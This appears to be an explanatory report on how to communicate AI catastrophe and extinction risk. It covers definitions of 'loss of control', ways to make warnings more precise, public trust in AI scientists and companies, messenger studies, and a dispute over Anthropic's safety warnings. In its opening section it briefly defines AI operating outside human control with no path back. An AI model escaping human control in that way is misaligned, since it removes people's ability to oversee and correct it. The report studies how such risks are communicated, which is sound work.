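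The meaning of "loss of control" also varies. The summary by Bengio and colleagues refers to AI operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The detailed chapter is stricter, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". People might have no clear path at first but find an easy one a week later, which would meet the first definition but not the second. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which treats loss of control as a matter of degree, found no common definition that governments and companies could act on. A probability of losing control is therefore hard to interpret without a definition, and it is not a probability of extinction.

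### Rewriting a vague warning

Warnings such as "AI could be catastrophic" are vague because a listener can't tell whether the speaker means the worst case or a likely one. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, people often use the related word "can" for the top of a range, much like "up to".

The sentence would fit two very different forecasts for 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey: a 62% chance of an event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and a 1–5% chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies.

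The table shows how a warning about the larger disaster becomes clearer with each addition. The figures, taken from the institute's survey, are illustrative, and other forecasters would give different ones.

| What to add | Example | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI could directly cause a very large number of deaths | The speaker means job losses or a stock market crash |
| Threshold | …more than 10% of humanity, within five years | Fifty deaths would be enough, or only extinction would count |
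| Period | …by 2050 | The disaster is due next year, or could be centuries away |
| Probability range | …with a chance of 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly | "Could" means "probably will", or the chance is one in a billion |
| Source | …according to the median expert in a survey in May and June 2026 | The figure is a measurement, or every expert agrees with it |
| Main disagreement | Experts disagree about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures in time | The experts differ only over how fast AI will progress |

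The complete warning might then read:

"AI could directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity over a five-year period. In a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Experts disagree about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before so many people died."

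The 1% and 5% figures are the middle expert estimates for two different scenarios, and many experts gave figures below 1% or above 5%. Some listeners may still take them as the lowest and highest estimates. The warning also doesn't include a probability of extinction, so a speaker who wants to warn about extinction needs a separate estimate for it.

The full version is about fifteen times as long as the original sentence, which is too long for a headline or a petition. A shorter one could be "Experts see a 1–5% chance that AI will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050". It leaves out the disagreement and the two scenarios but keeps the scale of the deaths, the experts' estimate of their likelihood and the date.

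## Who gives the warning and whether people trust it

A warning that states the death toll, the date and the probability can still fail if listeners distrust the person giving it. Research on how warnings about AI affect trust often measures trust in AI rather than trust in the person giving the warning.

### Trust in AI and trust in the speaker

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 Americans the same five chatbot conversations about health. For 116 of them, the only warning was the usual "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read cards about particular risks, each giving an example of a bad answer and explaining what was wrong with it.

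Everyone then rated their trust in AI for health information on a five-point scale. The average was 3.13 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary (effect size *d* = −0.45).

The people who knew least about how chatbots work had trusted them most, and the cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. This may be what a warning about unreliable advice should do, but the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

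The ratings don't show whether participants trusted whoever wrote the cards. Some comments suggest they checked the warnings against their own experience. One person objected that the AI in the examples "gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". People can't check a warning about extinction this way, so they may depend more on their opinion of the speaker.

### How far Americans trust AI scientists and companies

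Americans have a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, according to a 2023–2025 national panel reported in Walter, Ophir and colleagues' *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025). In 2024, 28% agreed that AI scientists were trustworthy, compared with 54% for climate scientists and 59% for scientists in general (Slashdot, *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped*).

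The same survey found that 49% considered AI scientists competent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have thought them competent without calling them trustworthy. But not all of these people actively distrusted them. When asked whether AI scientists shared their values, 15% of respondents agreed, 35% disagreed, and half took neither side.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024), the whole panel rated scientists in general, half also rated climate scientists, and the other half also rated scientists working on AI, so differences between the samples probably don't explain the gap.

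Walter and colleagues attribute the low opinion of AI scientists to one complaint, that their work has unintended consequences. In the 2024 figures, 59% agreed with this and 9% disagreed. But a scientist who warns about AI would probably agree too, so someone who distrusts AI scientists because their work seems dangerous might readily believe one who says it is.

Political ideology predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of climate scientists. That may have changed since the panel ended, because in September 2026 YouGov found a wide gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction from AI. The ratings of scientists in general may also be out of date, since *Enhancing Trust in Science* (Chan, 2025) reports that Americans' trust in science has declined since early 2025.

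Confidence in companies is also low. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59% of US adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These answers are about how companies behave, not whether they tell the truth, so a person could expect a company to be reckless and still believe its warnings.

### The same message from different people

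*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested whether the speaker matters by keeping each message the same and changing only whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. The study randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it consumes huge amounts of energy, or to read nothing.

The table shows how far each version moved people's beliefs about AI's effect on the environment, compared with the group that read nothing. The scale ran from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

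| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI consumes huge amounts of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message had a large effect, but who delivered it made almost no difference. Of the many other outcomes, the messenger detectably affected only one, how much people wanted a fridge with AI, and that result could easily be chance. The negative message also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although it was only about energy and emissions.

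This is weak evidence about warnings of extinction. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists' authority, and neither messenger was selling AI. People can also measure electricity use, and the speaker might matter more when a claim depends on expert judgement.

Other studies changed the speaker and the argument together. Field had AI experts read passages by different authors, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, but each passage made a different argument. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys included one video of Elon Musk and another about Stephen Hawking's views. Engagious replaced executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which changed the content as well as the messenger.

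No experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same extinction warning from a company executive, an academic and a government official. There also appears to be no experiment that randomly told some people that experts agree about extinction and others that experts disagree. Both would be fairly easy to run. For example, researchers could show people the 2023 extinction statement with only executives' signatures, only academics' signatures or none.

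Researchers should also ask people again some weeks later, because a message from a distrusted source can become more believable as people forget where they heard it. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) describes this "sleeper effect", which the psychologists Hovland and Weiss reported in 1951. Listeners who dismiss an executive's warning might partly believe it a month later.

Campaigners have started choosing new messengers without waiting for such experiments. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, pays online video creators to discuss the dangers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. View counts don't measure whether viewers believed the warning, or whether knowing it was paid for made them more suspicious.

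### Warnings from companies that build AI

A company that warns about its own product may be trying to advertise how powerful the product is, as some critics of the 2023 letters suspected. How much this should matter depends on how likely the company would be to give the same warning if there were no serious danger. By Bayes' rule,

*odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger) / P(warning if no danger)*

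Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious, or odds of 1 to 9. An independent scientist would warn about it 90% of the time if it were serious and 15% of the time if it weren't. The scientist's warning multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the chance to 40%. A company that likes the publicity might also warn 90% of the time if the danger were serious, but 60% of the time if it weren't, so its warning raises the chance to only about 14%.

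The figures are invented, but they show that an interest in warning is a reason to give the warning less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Companies also have an interest in reassuring their customers. If a company would warn 50% of the time when the danger was serious and only 5% of the time when it wasn't, its warning would raise the chance of serious danger to 53%, which is higher than after the scientist's warning. People who disagree about whether to believe AI executives may be disagreeing about which of these interests is stronger.

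The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement, organised a public statement accusing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of self-interest. It published *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

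The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as a "rare coalition", and they do disagree about a great deal. They include Huw Price, who defended taking extinction seriously; Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because he found its questions too "doomer"; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Because the signatories chose to sign, they are not a representative sample of the public, and the statement doesn't show how much ordinary people trust Anthropic.

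In an announcement that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. They also accuse it of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it.

Anthropic maintains that a careful company at the front of the field can push its competitors to be careful too. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said it wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the case at more length in October, in reply to an earlier critic. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he listed nine decisions that had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. For example, the company had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally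 available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of the criticism better.

Costs like these are the best reply to the charge that the warnings are only marketing, because a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have less reason to delay a product. Anthropic also told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). But Amodei himself estimated the cost of the delay, and companies have a legal reason to tell investors about anything that might go wrong. A reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff, so a costly decision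 may still benefit the company later.

Anthropic's warnings could be true even if every accusation in the November statement is fair. The signatories object mainly to the company's conduct, and racing to build self-improving AI would hardly be reckless if the technology were harmless. Dan Hendrycks organised both this statement and the 2023 one, which Amodei signed.

Critics also disagree about which way Anthropic's interests bias it. Heidy Khlaaf, in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, complains that the company has focused on possible catastrophes rather than present harms, and calls its reputation a "veneer of safety". Nate Soares, who signed the November statement, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He writes that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether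 AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and later called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". A listener who knows only that Anthropic has an interest can't tell whether to adjust its estimates up or down.

People who leave AI companies to speak out have less of a commercial motive. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and later addressed protesters outside its headquarters. A study of whether the public believes such people more than executives would be useful.

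### Dire messages that offer no remedy

Some campaigners worry that a frightening enough message makes people reject it, and perhaps the speaker too. The usual evidence is a 2011 paper on climate change by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They proposed that dire messages threaten the belief that the world is fair, because the victims would include innocent children. People who hold that belief strongly might protect it by denying the danger.

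In one experiment, students read an article on global warming that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, those who read the dire ending were more sceptical about global warming. In a second experiment, participants unscrambled sentences that described the world as either just or unjust, then watched alarming videos. Those given the just-world sentences became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

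Each experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and other researchers have failed to reproduce many findings that rely on subtle prompts like the unscrambled sentences. Feinberg and Willer also measured belief in global warming rather than trust in the speaker.

A much larger study, published in 2024 by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, found more mixed effects from gloomy messages. It tested 11 ways of communicating about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12%. But none of the 11 made people put more effort into a task that earned money for planting trees, and several made them put in less. The study didn't replicate the 2011 experiments, since it didn't test whether people who believe in a just world react differently.

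Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages generally work, and work better when they also explain what people can do. The evidence that they backfire without such an explanation is weaker.

The closest evidence for AI is Johanna's experiment, in which the frightening article lost some credibility but still raised perceived risk the most. She didn't vary the remedy separately from the tone, so the fear itself may have caused the loss of credibility. Many dire warnings about AI do propose a remedy, such as the shutdown Yudkowsky called for in *Time*.

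### Warnings that seem to fail

People might also stop listening after too many false alarms. The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested this in 2015 with a game in which participants received advice on whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Participants trusted the advice less when it included more false alarms. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

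Participants in the game saw the result after each decision, but nobody would be left after extinction to acknowledge that a warning had been right. So every extinction warning looks either premature or mistaken while people are alive to judge it.

How much a quiet decade should discredit a forecaster depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is right and that there is no risk at all. If the forecaster gave a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and nothing happens, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should barely fall:

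*(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%*

If the forecaster had given a 95% chance, the same calculation would give about 5%. People may remember a speaker who said "extinction is possible" as having been this confident, when the statement was closer to the earlier forecast. The 2023 pause letter could be misread this way. AI companies didn't take a six-month pause and no catastrophe followed, but the letter hadn't predicted one in that time.

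Speakers can protect themselves by giving a probability and a date, and by naming smaller events they expect to see first. Such events can also make warnings more believable, as the Hugging Face break-in seems to have done for Engagious's conservative focus groups.

### Admitting uncertainty

Experts may avoid admitting uncertainty because they fear it will make them look less trustworthy. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in 2020, in five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants read facts and figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some versions gave only a single figure, some added a numerical range, and others stated in words that the figure was uncertain.

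People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the figures and the source only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words. Readers may trust a range more because it suggests that someone has measured how wrong the figure could be, which a phrase such as "there is some uncertainty" leaves them to guess.

If this applies to AI, an expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at "1% to 5%" should lose less trust than one who calls its likelihood only "uncertain", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does for loss of control. But van der Bles and colleagues studied facts that statisticians and scientists can measure, where a range comes from data. A range for extinction from AI comes largely from judgement, and some critics object to putting numbers on such judgements. The range could also be so wide, perhaps 0.1% to 30%, that listeners would conclude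 the expert doesn't know. That conclusion might be fair, and an expert who narrowed the range to avoid it would be asking for more trust than the evidence supports.
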